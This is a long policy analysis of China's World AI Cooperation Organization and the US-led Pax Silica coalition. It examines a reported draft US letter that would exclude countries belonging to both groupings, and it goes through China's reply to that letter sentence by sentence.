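| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
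| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |
| Total | 29 | 37 |

Kemelova (2026), in *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions*, names Egypt and Qatar among the original signatories. Qatar joined Pax Silica in January, so its signature would have put a second country in both groupings, alongside Kazakhstan. Kemelova's account is probably mistaken, because SESEC's list reaches exactly 29 signatories without Egypt and Qatar. In October, *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the London think tank RUSI, still counted Kazakhstan as the only Pax Silica signatory in WAICO.

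The two groupings differ sharply in wealth. Of the 29 original WAICO signatories, only Russia and Oman were high-income countries in the World Bank's 2025 classification. Most of the 25 Pax Silica signatories are rich. No member of the G7 or the EU signed in Shanghai, and India, which is in Pax Silica, is the only one of the five original BRICS countries that stayed out. (The others are Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa.)

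WAICO is strongest in Central Asia, where only Turkmenistan is missing, and in Southeast Asia. Seven of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, had signed by August, while two others, Singapore and the Philippines, were in Pax Silica. Latin America leaned towards the United States. Five countries there had joined the American initiative in June, while only four signed in Shanghai. These were Brazil and three states with long-running disputes with Washington, namely Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

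A Chinese state-linked science exchange centre, cited by SESEC, estimates that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's land and people. Their share of the population is nearer 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. Still, the group is large for a new organisation, and not all of its members are American adversaries. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran face heavy US sanctions and have little chance of buying the best American chips, so they gave up almost nothing by signing. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia and South Africa had more to lose, so their signatures are better evidence of how attractive the Chinese offer is.

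### What China has to offer

Chinese open-weight models are the best-known part of what China can provide, but nobody needs WAICO to get them, since anyone can already download them, including companies in the US. Poorer governments often lack people who can adapt a model to a local language, run it safely on public data and keep it working after foreign consultants leave. If WAICO's training and joint research address that shortage, membership will give these governments something they can't get by downloading a model.

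The matching platform could help in a similar way. A health ministry that wants software for reading X-rays may not know which suppliers are good, and a supplier may not know about the ministry. At the July conference, China's economic planning agency published a collection of successful AI projects covering more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security. These were Chinese government documents, separate from the WAICO agreement, but they suggest the sort of project Beijing has in mind.

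Computing power is harder for China to share, because it has much less than the US, and its own developers need it. Beijing can still finance a few showcase data centres or let members rent time on machines in China, but it can't equip 36 other countries at anything like the scale an American supplier could. Members will probably still need Nvidia chips, and therefore American export licences, whatever they sign in Shanghai.

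The remaining benefit is influence over rules. Zhaslan Madiyev, the Kazakh minister who signed the agreement, said that countries now compete for "the opportunity to help shape international AI rules", as quoted by Kemelova. Small states rarely get that opportunity, because companies in a few countries design the technology and the largest markets regulate it. WAICO gives its members a seat on a Council that takes decisions, whereas the UN dialogue in Geneva was a forum for discussion. How much influence a seat brings depends on the voting rules and on whether anybody outside the organisation follows the Council's decisions.

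Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to leading Chinese models, which would have undercut these efforts. The timing was awkward because the government had just promised to spread AI to the developing world and had denounced technological blockades. Limits on all foreigners would also have affected WAICO's members unless Beijing exempted them, and the published accounts of the agreement mention no guarantee that members will receive new models.

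China could reasonably have defended such a limit, because a general security rule is different from a blockade against one rival, and the US had restricted two Anthropic models in June out of concern about cyberattacks. But that defence would have undermined China's best argument, which is that buyers of its technology don't depend on a foreign government for access. The strongest open-weight models available in December 2026 were still Chinese, so Beijing had not cut off the supply, although it could still hold back particular models or delay their release abroad. Buyers can draw much the same lesson from this as from the Anthropic order, which is that neither government has committed to keeping its best models available.

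### Development body, rival forum or export channel

Chinese officials describe WAICO as a development organisation, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Its first priority is the one governments ranked highest in the UN consultations, and most of its signatories are poor or middle-income countries with little AI industry. SESEC calls it a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI. The comparison helps explain WAICO's appeal, since the OECD's members are mostly rich and wrote their AI principles before many African governments had an AI policy. WAICO's members did have other forums, though. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had seats in the Global Partnership, and all 37 could speak in Geneva.

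The development reading still rests on intentions, which is its weakness. By the end of July, China had not announced a budget, a number of training places or a schedule for WAICO. Pax Silica faced a similar complaint that month, but Washington had at least invited bids for its cargo system.

Some observers instead see WAICO as a challenge to the United Nations. Tanner and colleagues write that China has "ambitions to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance". SESEC likewise sees WAICO as the result of years of work on an alternative to existing rules. Their view has some support, because the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the UN dialogue, in New York in May 2027, while WAICO will have a permanent headquarters and staff. If the UN process lapses, the Shanghai body could become by default the place where developing countries discuss AI.

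On 17 July, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian how WAICO relates to the UN's own platforms on AI. Xinhua's *外交部：将推动世界人工智能合作组织尽早启动运转* (2026) reports that Lin said China had always wanted global AI governance to take place within the UN framework. As proof, Lin cited a General Assembly resolution on capacity-building that China had promoted and that passed by consensus. Lin did not describe any formal link, such as a duty to report to the General Assembly. WAICO is legally independent, and its member governments can ignore the UN dialogue.

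Even so, WAICO is a weak rival to the UN at present. Guterres is unlikely to have flown to Shanghai to endorse an organisation he saw as a competitor, and one without the US, the EU, India or Japan can't claim to speak for the world. China also gains from a strong UN process, because developing countries have most of the votes in the General Assembly and often side with Beijing. WAICO competes more directly with groups China doesn't belong to, such as the G7 and the OECD, whose members have been writing AI principles for years.

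The argument that WAICO is a channel for Chinese standards and exports rests largely on what officials and members have said about its work. Ma Zhaoxu mentioned technical guidelines in July 2025, before the organisation had a charter. A year later, Lin said China wanted to align countries' AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Six signatories belong to the RCC, a regional body of post-Soviet communications authorities. Its notice, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), lists harmonising technical standards and making systems work together among WAICO's main functions.

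Standards can decide who wins a contract, even when no supplier is banned. For example, a WAICO working group might write a specification for how a city's cameras, data centre and AI models should exchange data, with Chinese engineers supplying the first draft because they have the most experience in the group. If a member government then copied the specification into a public tender, Chinese companies could bid at once because their products would already comply, while an American or European competitor would have to redesign its own. Once the system was running, replacing any part of it with a competitor's equipment would cost extra.

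SESEC compares this pattern with the Belt and Road Initiative, the programme through which China has financed ports, railways and power plants abroad since 2013, often using Chinese contractors. It also notes that Beijing already hosts a World Data Organization, so China now has one new body for data governance and another for AI. SESEC says it is still unclear whether WAICO's open structure will produce real pluralism or Chinese-led standards.

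Common standards may help China export its technology, but they also help buyers, who can then mix suppliers. Open-source software is harder to use to lock in a government than a closed product, because a dissatisfied government can hire someone else to maintain it. Larger members such as Brazil and Indonesia have industries of their own and are unlikely to approve whatever Beijing drafts. The US was also doing something similar through the AI Opportunity Statement and its AI exports programme, so a government that objects to WAICO because it might sell Chinese technology would have to object to both of those as well.

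The export reading fits the evidence best, but the development reading could also be true. A Chinese firm that installs a cheap crop-forecasting system in Zambia has made a sale and may also have helped farmers. The main danger for the customer is in the terms of the deal: who holds the data, whether the system runs on other companies' chips, and how much it costs to leave. An early sign will be whether WAICO's working groups adopt standards from established bodies such as the UN's telecommunications agency, where Western companies also take part, or write their own.

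## The draft American letter reported on 14 August 2026

Four weeks after the signing in Shanghai, Reuters reported that the United States was preparing to make governments choose between the two groupings. Its sources were an internal State Department draft and a US official who spoke anonymously because officials were still discussing the matter. According to the copy of the story in The Jerusalem Post, the draft was a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Under the draft, Washington would exclude countries from its coalition if they also signed up to China's framework.

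### What Reuters saw

Reuters published a little over 40 words of the letter. In them, officials tell governments that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urge them to "choose deliberately" on AI. They call signing the Pax Silica Declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". The demand is that this signature "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Officials did not name China in the letter.

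The anonymous official was more direct, telling Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". The official said a country could hardly be a credible partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative "designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI".

The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when Washington meant to send it or whether officials would change it first. The State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". In August, the letter was therefore good evidence of what some officials wanted, but not yet of American policy. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) likewise attributed the thinking behind the letter to "at least some U.S. officials".

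Other outlets described the letter less carefully. PYMNTS's *US Weighs Banning Nations From Pax Silica* says it was addressed to members of the coalition, but at least ten of the 35 addressees had not joined. Lazarus wrote that the move was "explicitly designed" to deprive China of chips, models and minerals. Reuters had presented this as an American hope, and none of the sentences it quoted from the letter mention that aim. Qi and Yin (2026) wrote in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that the US was reportedly already pressuring dozens of countries, but Reuters had found only an unsent draft.

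The State Department had published the 35 names on 26 June, as MLex reported that day. Estonia had signed the AI Opportunity Statement, so at least one European government was among the letter's addressees. In Pax Silica itself, nine of the Declaration's 25 signatories are European, counting the EU. The Next Web noticed that Reuters had named no European country among the members and wondered whether any European capital would receive the letter. It wrongly added that nobody outside Washington could know until the 35 names came out.

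### What different governments stood to lose

Officials addressed the letter to governments that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement, but the penalty concerns the Declaration. A government that had signed the Declaration but not the Statement would not receive the letter, though the warning applied to it. For the recipients, the stakes depended on whether they had also signed the Declaration.

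Japan and India had signed both American texts. Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) lists India among the signatories in June. Such a government keeps everything it has if it stays out of WAICO, and gives up only the freedom to join later. If it joined, it would risk its access to shared investment projects. Helberg described other benefits at the Hudson Institute in January, including working groups, talks on preferential market access for minerals, and pilot projects that would start with a few countries and spread to the rest if they worked. The Atlantic Council also expected signatories to get "concierge" service.

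In the sentences Reuters quoted, the United States does not threaten other governments' separate agreements with Washington or their export licences for chips. Most governments would probably miss those more than membership of Pax Silica.

Bahrain had signed only the AI Opportunity Statement. *Signing of the Joint Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Partnership* (nasser.bh, 2026), on the website of Bahrain's national security adviser, presents the text as a joint statement between Bahrain and the United States, signed by Bahrain's ambassador and Helberg. Because Bahrain had not signed the Declaration, it could lose only some American goodwill and its chance of admission, so the letter would in effect be a condition of entry. Estonia was in much the same position but also had an observer's seat to lose, though Washington would struggle to cut it off from an initiative that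 the whole EU had joined.

Kazakhstan, the only country known to have signed both the Declaration and the WAICO agreement, was the only one with something to lose immediately. Its stake in Pax Silica included the economic security zone that Washington had announced in June. But it had not yet ratified the WAICO agreement, and could easily get out of the conflict by leaving it unratified without a public announcement.

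It could also argue about the wording. The demand concerns "membership", and WAICO had no members in August 2026 because no state had completed ratification. WAICO also allows observers, who are not members. The rival initiative must also be "duplicative" and have expectations that conflict with American ones. WAICO's priorities are training, matching buyers with suppliers, and support for the United Nations, none of which duplicates a project to secure chips and minerals. The official's remark to Reuters implies a stricter test, under which it is enough that China designed the organisation. Since the Declaration has no membership rules, Washington would decide which test to apply.

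### The argument for exclusivity

No American official had published a full argument for the demand by August. The draft, the official's comments and Helberg's remarks in January suggest one along these lines:

1. Countries that share supply chains need to trust each other.
2. Export controls fail if technology can reach China through a member with close ties there.
3. Investment and access to technology should go to governments that commit themselves.
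4. Therefore, a government in Pax Silica should not also belong to WAICO.

The claim about trust is strong because China had shown in 2025 that it could hold up foreign factories by requiring licences for rare earths, and a partner that depends on Beijing is open to the same pressure. Helberg spoke of "a generational decision about integrating our supply chains" and did not want to learn from a headline that a foreign military owned a partner's biggest port. But officials can find out who owns a port, and they could not infer it from WAICO membership, since a government could sell its main port to a Chinese state company without joining any AI organisation.

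Helberg said he judged countries by their actions, which he called "trust but verify". He also distinguished minerals, which he said are "just not that sensitive", from semiconductor manufacturing. Washington needs to trust a country that houses its newest chips far more than one that sells it ore. The published sentences of the letter do not make this distinction.

Chip leaks are a serious problem too, but they have little to do with WAICO. Trade records point to smuggling through Malaysia in 2024–25, before WAICO existed. Malaysia has since signed the WAICO agreement, but it is not in Pax Silica, so Washington cannot threaten to expel it. Chinese companies may also use advanced chips by renting time on machines abroad. The US Commerce Department was examining such remote access in August, according to The Next Web. The remedy in both cases is to track the chips and check who is using them.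 Expelling a government could make that harder, since signatories of the Declaration have at least recognised the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technology.

American chip sales to China weaken the argument further. In December 2025 Helberg defended the approval of some Nvidia exports to China as part of spreading American technology, according to the Kyiv Post. Washington can fairly answthat a licensed sale of a particular chip is different from the uncontrolled spread of the best ones. But a partner might still ask why it should stay out of an organisation that offers training when Nvidia may sell H200 chips to approved customers in China.

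The claim about benefits is the strongest. If a government can share in joint projects without changing its policies, the partners that do screen investments and enforce controls carry the burden for everyone, and they will eventually stop. But this argument supports conditions on what governments do, such as reporting where their chips are before they receive more. It gives no particular reason to ask which organisations they belong to.

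Washington had not been applying such a test. Its plans for Pax Pass, the port system, included Indonesia, which was outside Pax Silica. Indonesia signed the WAICO agreement two weeks after the State Department invited bids for the system. Bean pointed out that most of the benefits Washington could withhold were still to come.

Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion also requires that joining WAICO conflict with the purpose of Pax Silica. The official asserted this in speaking of a "competing vision". The two do differ somewhat in outlook. Startmag reports that Helberg favours "innovation sovereignty" over the "digital sovereignty" promoted in the UN's Global Digital Compact, which Helberg believes could lead to "synchronized mediocrity". Helping to carry out that compact is one of WAICO's three priorities. But UN member states, including most of the countries in Pax Silica, agreed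 on the compact in 2024, so Washington can hardly treat support for it as a sign of disloyalty.

Technical standards are a better reason for concern. If WAICO's members adopted Chinese specifications for their public networks, they would find it harder to build the Declaration's "trusted information networks" with American or European suppliers, and the two memberships would conflict in practice. This was a forecast, since WAICO was not yet operating in August 2026. Washington could reply that it had to act before governments installed Chinese systems. Whether the demand is convincing depends largely on how likely this outcome seems and whether Washington could prevent it more easily by offering better equipment.

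### Objections and possible replies

Long before the letter, Singapore and the European Commission had described the Declaration as non-binding, which gave them grounds for a legal objection. They could now complain that Washington was adding an obligation after they had joined, and the lack of an exclusivity clause in the text supports that complaint.

Even without a legal penalty, American officials could stop inviting a government to meetings and projects. Helberg said in January that the US was "involved in everything" in Pax Silica. The Next Web described the letter as an attempt to make up for the Declaration being non-binding. It would only partly do that, because the US cannot prevent Japan or the EU from continuing to work with a country it has dropped.

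The demand is also hard to reconcile with the State Department's promise at the launch, quoted by IBTimes UK, that Pax Silica was "not about isolating others". Wong and colleagues contrast the draft with another of Helberg's January remarks, that anyone who applied a "purity test" to partners "would quickly run out of friends". That comparison is a little unfair, because Helberg had been asked about countries that dealt with both sides in the past and replied that he wanted to look to the future. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement after joining Pax Silica, so a complaint about its conduct would be consistent with that answer.

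Another exchange at the same event is harder to reconcile with the letter. Ken Moriyasu of Nikkei Asia asked whether several mineral-rich countries on good terms with China, including Kazakhstan and Indonesia, were too much "on the fence" to include. Helberg replied "Probably not" and added that "if you want to compete, you have to meet people where they are". He gave the example of Italy, which had joined China's Belt and Road Initiative and later left. Italy signed the Pax Silica Declaration in July 2026. Washington could point out that Helberg also spoke of standards it expected of partners, but he did not name staying out of Chinese organisations as one of them.

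Helberg was welcoming again in June, when he presented the AI Opportunity Statement. According to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026), he said that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction. He was talking about regulation, so the letter would not directly contradict him. Still, governments that signed after hearing this speech would have had little warning that the US might restrict their diplomacy within weeks.

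Several analysts doubted that pressure would work. Rui Ma, a China analyst quoted by The Next Web, argued that the world was watching one side weaponise supply chains while the other promoted open technology. Ma added that alliances are not permanent and that incentives change. The chief executive of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, said in August that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads, a figure that supports part of Ma's argument.

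Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who advises companies on political risk, called Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" but questioned the forced choice. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), he asked why governments already wary of depending on the US should rely on Trump's policies, which might not last. Bean considers Pax Silica's projects largely consistent with what both American parties want. The coalition could therefore outlast Trump, but it is less certain that a later administration would keep the ban on dual membership. If the ban were dropped, a government that had left WAICO to satisfy Trump would have given up its seat for nothing.

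According to experts in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the US had also undermined its own offer by making erratic decisions about access to advanced models and paying too little attention to the spread of Chinese ones. Wong and colleagues advise Southeast Asian governments to resist the American demand, because the June restriction on Anthropic's models showed that Washington could cut them off at will, and because Chinese models are considerably cheaper. For Cambodia and Laos, though, they think building basic skills matters far more than balancing between the two powers.

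Washington's best reply is that these countries still want American chips. Wong and colleagues describe a data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam that will run 170,000 Nvidia accelerators from early 2027, about as many chips as the world's leading AI supercomputer had two years earlier. That gives the US considerable leverage over Indonesia. But Indonesia got this project without joining Pax Silica, and the published sentences of the letter don't threaten chip supplies. Such a threat would be far more frightening, but it would also cost Nvidia sales and confirm what the critics say about dependence.

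India's case shows how persuasion might work better. In March, Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India, a research centre in New Delhi, had advised Washington to avoid coercion and to promise not to withdraw its technology arbitrarily. In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) expected India to keep hedging against too much dependence on the US. He wrote that if India did shut Chinese companies out of its AI supply chains, it would be for its own reasons, as with Huawei's telecoms equipment. India is already in Pax Silica and outside WAICO, as the letter asks, without having been given an ultimatum.

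Chinese commentators raised similar objections within two days. The observers cited by Qi and Yin called the demand a zero-sum manoeuvre that could split the industry's supply chains and was "doomed to fail". They contrasted it with Chinese cooperation, which they described as based on openness. The warning about supply chains is reasonable, but the contrast is too flattering to Beijing, which requires licences for rare earths and was considering limits on foreign access to its best models.

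## The Chinese reply, sentence by sentence

Martina's Reuters story of 14 August, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), already included China's first response. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China objected to treating trade and technology as political matters, which would "only stifle global AI advances" and help nobody. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, had also made this stock complaint in July, when it accused the US of "politicizing and instrumentalising technology" after American officials threatened to sanction Chinese companies for training their models on the output of American ones.

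State newspapers published more responses on Sunday 16 August. Qi and Yin quoted Li Yong, a council member of the China Society for WTO Studies, who argued that the American plan could create two sets of AI standards and applications and shift the costs onto the whole world. This is a serious economic objection because developers everywhere gain from selling one product to one large market. Hu Qimu, of a Chinese forum on the digital economy, added that American companies are strong in algorithms but need factories and other businesses to put them to profitable use, and China has many of those.

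The article's example was Apple, which was reportedly testing memory chips from two Chinese makers during a shortage. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the administration did not want Apple to buy them. Avoiding Chinese suppliers can evidently be expensive, though Apple, unlike a foreign government, has to obey American law.

China Daily's editorial that evening, *Washington should stop creating division by coercing other nations to take sides* (2026), was harsher. The newspaper accused the US of weaponising technological competition and of blocking others wherever it can't lead. It told Americans to respect "the right of countries to independently choose their cooperation partners", condemned "bloc confrontation" and blamed a zero-sum mindset. Lin used all three ideas on 19 August, but without the accusations. The editorial and Lin's remarks probably followed the same official line, since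 the Communist Party's publicity department runs China Daily.

On 17 August the Chinese-language Global Times quoted Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry's institute, who described Pax Silica as the underlying framework and the AI Opportunity Statement as softer packaging for it. The draft letter gives this reading some support, since it warned the Statement's signatories about the Declaration. Hu told the paper that a divided market would push China to build an AI industry less dependent on Western technology. If Hu is right, China might lose less from a split than the other Chinese commentary suggested.

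The foreign ministry waited until its third briefing after the Reuters story to address the letter, when The Paper asked about it. At the first briefing, The Paper asked about an earthquake in Indonesia and nobody raised the letter (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on August 17, 2026*, 2026). Nobody raised it the next day either, but spokesperson Lin Jian did defend joint research after Australia's foreign minister had reportedly asked two universities to end collaborations with Chinese institutions. Lin said China opposed "abusing the concept of national security" to restrict normal cooperation (*Regular Press Conference on August 18, 2026*, 2026).

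### The wording in Chinese and English

State television had posted its Chinese text by 15:27 on 19 August, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its English transcript at 17:30. The answer has four sentences in both versions. The literal translations below follow Xinhua's Chinese text, and the last column comes from its English story from that evening.

| Sentence | Ministry's English | Chinese, literally | Xinhua's English |
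|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is a "precious asset shared by all humanity" | "precious wealth" common to all humanity | left out |
| 2 | countries "decide for themselves who they wish to partner with" | countries "choose cooperation partners" | countries "choose their cooperation partners" |
| 3 | "forcing countries to take sides" | "going in for choosing sides and lining up" | "taking sides" |
| 3 | "bloc confrontation" | "camp confrontation" | "camp-based confrontation" |
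| 4 | "advocate solidarity" | "keep pulling together" | "pursue solidarity and mutual benefit" |
| 4 | "respect digital sovereignty of all countries" | "respect each country's digital sovereignty" | "respect all countries' digital sovereignty" |
| 4 | "just and equitable" governance | "fair and reasonable" governance | "fair and reasonable" governance |

The most important difference is the word "forcing". The Chinese phrase is *gao xuanbian zhandui*. *Gao*, "to go in for", often carries disapproval in official Chinese, but nothing in the phrase means compulsion. Xinhua's English story has no word for compulsion either. The Reuters story *China urges respect for digital sovereignty in AI race* (Wang and Lee, 2026) describes China as opposed to "taking sides and forming camps".

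If Lin opposed taking sides as such, Japan or Australia would be wrong to side with Washington even by free choice. That would contradict Lin's previous sentence, which said that all countries may choose their partners. The word "forcing" removes the contradiction. Chinese readers could infer the compulsion from The Paper's question, which was about an American demand. But the Chinese wording also lets Beijing criticize a government that joins an American grouping willingly.

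The difference between "bloc" and "camp-based" matters less. Both translate *zhenying duikang*, and Xinhua's Russian service used the Russian for "bloc confrontation" that same evening, so the difference looks like a translator's choice.

Some outlets published only part of the exchange. Xinhua's English story leaves out the reply's opening sentence about humanity. State television's text describes the question only as one about a "co-signing" requirement and doesn't mention that the dispute was about belonging to two groupings. The Paper, which asked the question, printed it in full.

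Lin spoke of choosing partners and did not mention choosing models, chips or suppliers. Similarly, the published sentences of the letter restrict membership of organisations but not purchases. A government that stayed out of WAICO to please Washington could keep running Chinese open-weight models.

Other Chinese statements that month went further. On 24 August, after a US official urged countries in the Americas to replace Chinese technology suppliers, Lin told the US to stop interfering with "sovereign nations' right to independently choose cooperation partners", according to the ministry's *Regular Press Conference on August 24, 2026* (2026). These "partners" clearly included companies that sell equipment. The next day, in *Forcing Others to Pick Sides in AI Gains No Support*, a comment in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Tang (2026) called it "tech hegemonism" to demand a choice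 "between different technological systems". Describing Lin's answer of 19 August as a defence of the right to choose AI models adds something he did not say.

### Where the phrases came from

Much of the answer came from Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). In Chinese, Lin's opening sentence is identical to one in the speech. The speech also contains the call for solidarity, the phrase "just and equitable system" and the closing words about shared prosperity and common security. Xi did not use "bloc confrontation", "zero-sum" or "digital sovereignty", and did not discuss a right to choose partners. The ministry therefore put its response to the letter between phrases that Xi had already used.

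The idea that AI belongs to everyone predates the speech. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". In June 2026, Mao Ning told reporters that AI "should not be owned by major countries", according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026).

"Bloc confrontation" comes from security diplomacy. Chatham House (2025) traces complaints about "a Cold War mentality and bloc politics" back to Jiang Zemin, China's leader in the 1990s. It also finds that words expressing a sense of American hostility have become much more common since 2018 in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. In April 2022 Xi made the phrase part of a Global Security Initiative. According to China Daily's *Xi proposes Global Security Initiative* (2022), he said countries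 should "say no to group politics and bloc confrontation" and respect the "independent choices of development paths and social systems" that people make in different countries. Lin combined the same two ideas four years later, but applied the second to the choice of AI partners instead of social systems.

The targets in 2022 were American-led security groups. That week Foreign Minister Wang Yi criticised countries eager to form exclusive "small circles". The Hindu's *Xi’s “Global Security Initiative” looks to counter Quad* notes that Chinese officials had used such terms for the Quad (the US, Japan, India and Australia) and AUKUS (a defence pact among Australia, Britain and the US). Wang also said that American policy in the Indo-Pacific was "becoming a byword for 'bloc politics'", according to MERICS's *A return of bloc politics?*. Asia Society's *China’s Response to the Quad* quotes a later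 ministry warning about "small cliques and stoking bloc confrontation".

China later made a similar complaint about supply chains. In October 2025, when the G7 was reportedly about to announce an alliance to produce critical minerals, the ministry told it to stop disrupting trade with the "self-made rules of a group" (Xinhua's *China urges G7 to stop disrupting intl trade order* (2025)). This is the closest precedent for the complaint about Pax Silica.

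The phrase did not fit Pax Silica well at first. The Pax Silica Declaration is non-binding and leaves members free to trade with China, whereas AUKUS is meant to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. The draft letter made the Chinese charge more accurate, because a rule against belonging to both groupings would start to turn them into opposed camps.

"Digital sovereignty" has a different history. In a 2010 white paper, China claimed jurisdiction over the internet on its territory. At a 2015 conference in Wuzhen, Xi proposed "cyber sovereignty" as a global principle, meaning that each state should decide how to develop and regulate its own internet. China's cybersecurity law, in force since 2017, also invokes this principle. Many Western governments regarded it as a defence of censorship, since China blocks many foreign websites.

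The newer term, "digital sovereignty" (*shuzi zhuquan*), can also cover data, cloud services, chips and AI. It also has friendlier associations, because European governments use it to describe their wish to depend less on American technology. Lin could therefore appeal to governments that would never endorse "cyber sovereignty". Meanwhile, Beijing has continued its older internet diplomacy and extended it to AI. In July 2026, it gave a new UN body a paper on cyber governance that discusses AI-related risks, according to *Widening scope of digital and AI governance* (Cai, 2026).

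Lin didn't define digital sovereignty, the phrase Reuters put in its headline, and the letter doesn't obviously violate it. If the term means deciding which technology and suppliers a country uses, a rule about joining organisations hardly affects it, and if it covers every government decision about AI, it adds little to ordinary sovereignty.

### The 2023 Initiative

China had set out most of these ideas at greater length in its Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Belt and Road forum, according to the ministry's *Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China stands by the text, which it submitted again in November 2025 as its contribution to a UN panel on science and technology.

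In the Initiative, China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". This objection depends on a group's purpose. It would cover a group meant to starve China of resources, the hope that Reuters attributed to Washington, but not an exclusive group meant only to protect its members' secrets. China also opposes "disrupting the global AI supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Beijing presumably had American chip controls in mind, though critics can apply the same words to China's own minerals policy.

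The Initiative treats sovereignty mainly as a duty on suppliers, and it does not use the term "digital sovereignty". It says countries that provide AI products and services abroad should "respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws". This would bind China more than Lin's answer does, because China is a leading supplier of AI models. Lin's answer mostly restrains whoever objects to a country's choice of partner, which in August meant the United States.

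### Can a club set conditions of membership?

Lin's short answer implies an argument along these lines:

1. AI belongs to all humanity.
2. Every state may choose its own partners in AI.
3. Pressing a state to choose between partners violates that right.
4. Therefore, the United States should drop its demand.

He stated the first two points. He also opposed the pressure, though without calling it unlawful, and he left the conclusion to his listeners.

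The claim that AI belongs to humanity is more reasonable if it means that every country should share in the benefits. China can point to its 2023 call to make AI technologies "available to the public under open-source terms", and its companies have done more of this than the leading American ones. The literal claim is harder to defend. Scientists from many countries did build the field, and Xi began his speech by mentioning a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. But chips and models have owners, and if AI belonged to everyone, Alibaba would have no more right than OpenAI to keep anything back. China's argument doesn't depend on the claim, since sovereign states may choose their partners regardless of who owns AI.

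The inference from a right to choose partners to a ban on pressure is much weaker. The US, Japan and Australia have the same right, so they may refuse to work with a government that joins WAICO. Under the draft letter, a government could still sign whatever it liked and would lose only benefits that the others had offered voluntarily. Other groups set similar conditions. Countries that join the EU must give up their separate trade agreements, and Poland and Hungary left a Central European free-trade area when they joined in 2004. Few people would say this violated their sovereignty.

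International law gives China some support, but not much. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state may not coerce another over matters that the other is entitled to decide freely, including its foreign policy. But the court did not regard an American trade embargo and cuts in aid as a breach of that principle, and losing a place in Pax Silica is much milder than an embargo. China could instead cite a 1970 UN General Assembly declaration that no state may use economic or political measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights. The wording is broad enough to cover the letter, but states have never agreed where hard bargaining ends and coercion begins.

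China's best answer is that Pax Silica differs from an ordinary club because its members and Taiwan design and make nearly all the most advanced chips, so a country that loses their goodwill has few other suppliers. Washington would also be adding the condition after governments had joined. The point about chips would be stronger if the letter threatened to withhold them.

China's complaint is therefore stronger as a political argument than as a legal one. A small country can get better terms while two powers compete for it, and an American ultimatum would reduce that advantage even if it violated none of the country's rights.

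### China's own conduct

China appears to follow its own principle on rival AI groupings, since the published accounts of WAICO's founding agreement mention no rule against joining Pax Silica. China's record in other areas is more mixed.

China uses its near-monopoly on rare earths to put pressure on other countries through export licences, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 Initiative. Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesman, defended the changes to China's export controls in October 2025, in reply to reports of the G7's minerals alliance. He said they were "consistent with international practice" and served peace and non-proliferation, according to Xinhua. Many countries do license sensitive exports, and a licence does not set conditions on which organisations the buyer joins. But China imposed its April 2025 controls days after Trump's tariffs, so they look more like retaliation.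 The US also gives security reasons for its chip controls, and Beijing does not accept them.

Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to leading Chinese models. These would not stop anyone from choosing partners, but they would conflict with the claim that AI is an asset shared by all humanity. China could answer that it had only discussed such limits and that it had a long record of openness. In the ministry's *Regular Press Conference on August 20, 2026* (2026), Lin said that China's "open-source and universally beneficial innovation" had given more countries access to affordable advanced technology. The popularity of Chinese models supports his claim, though the defence will work only as long as Chinese companies keep releasing their best models.

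Taiwan is a harder case for China, and it came up in the next question on 19 August. Lin replied that the world's commitment to the "one-China principle" was "not to be shaken". Under this principle, a government cannot have diplomatic relations with both Beijing and Taipei, and China breaks off relations with any that recognises Taipei. Governments therefore face a forced choice much like the one in the American draft, but with a heavier penalty.

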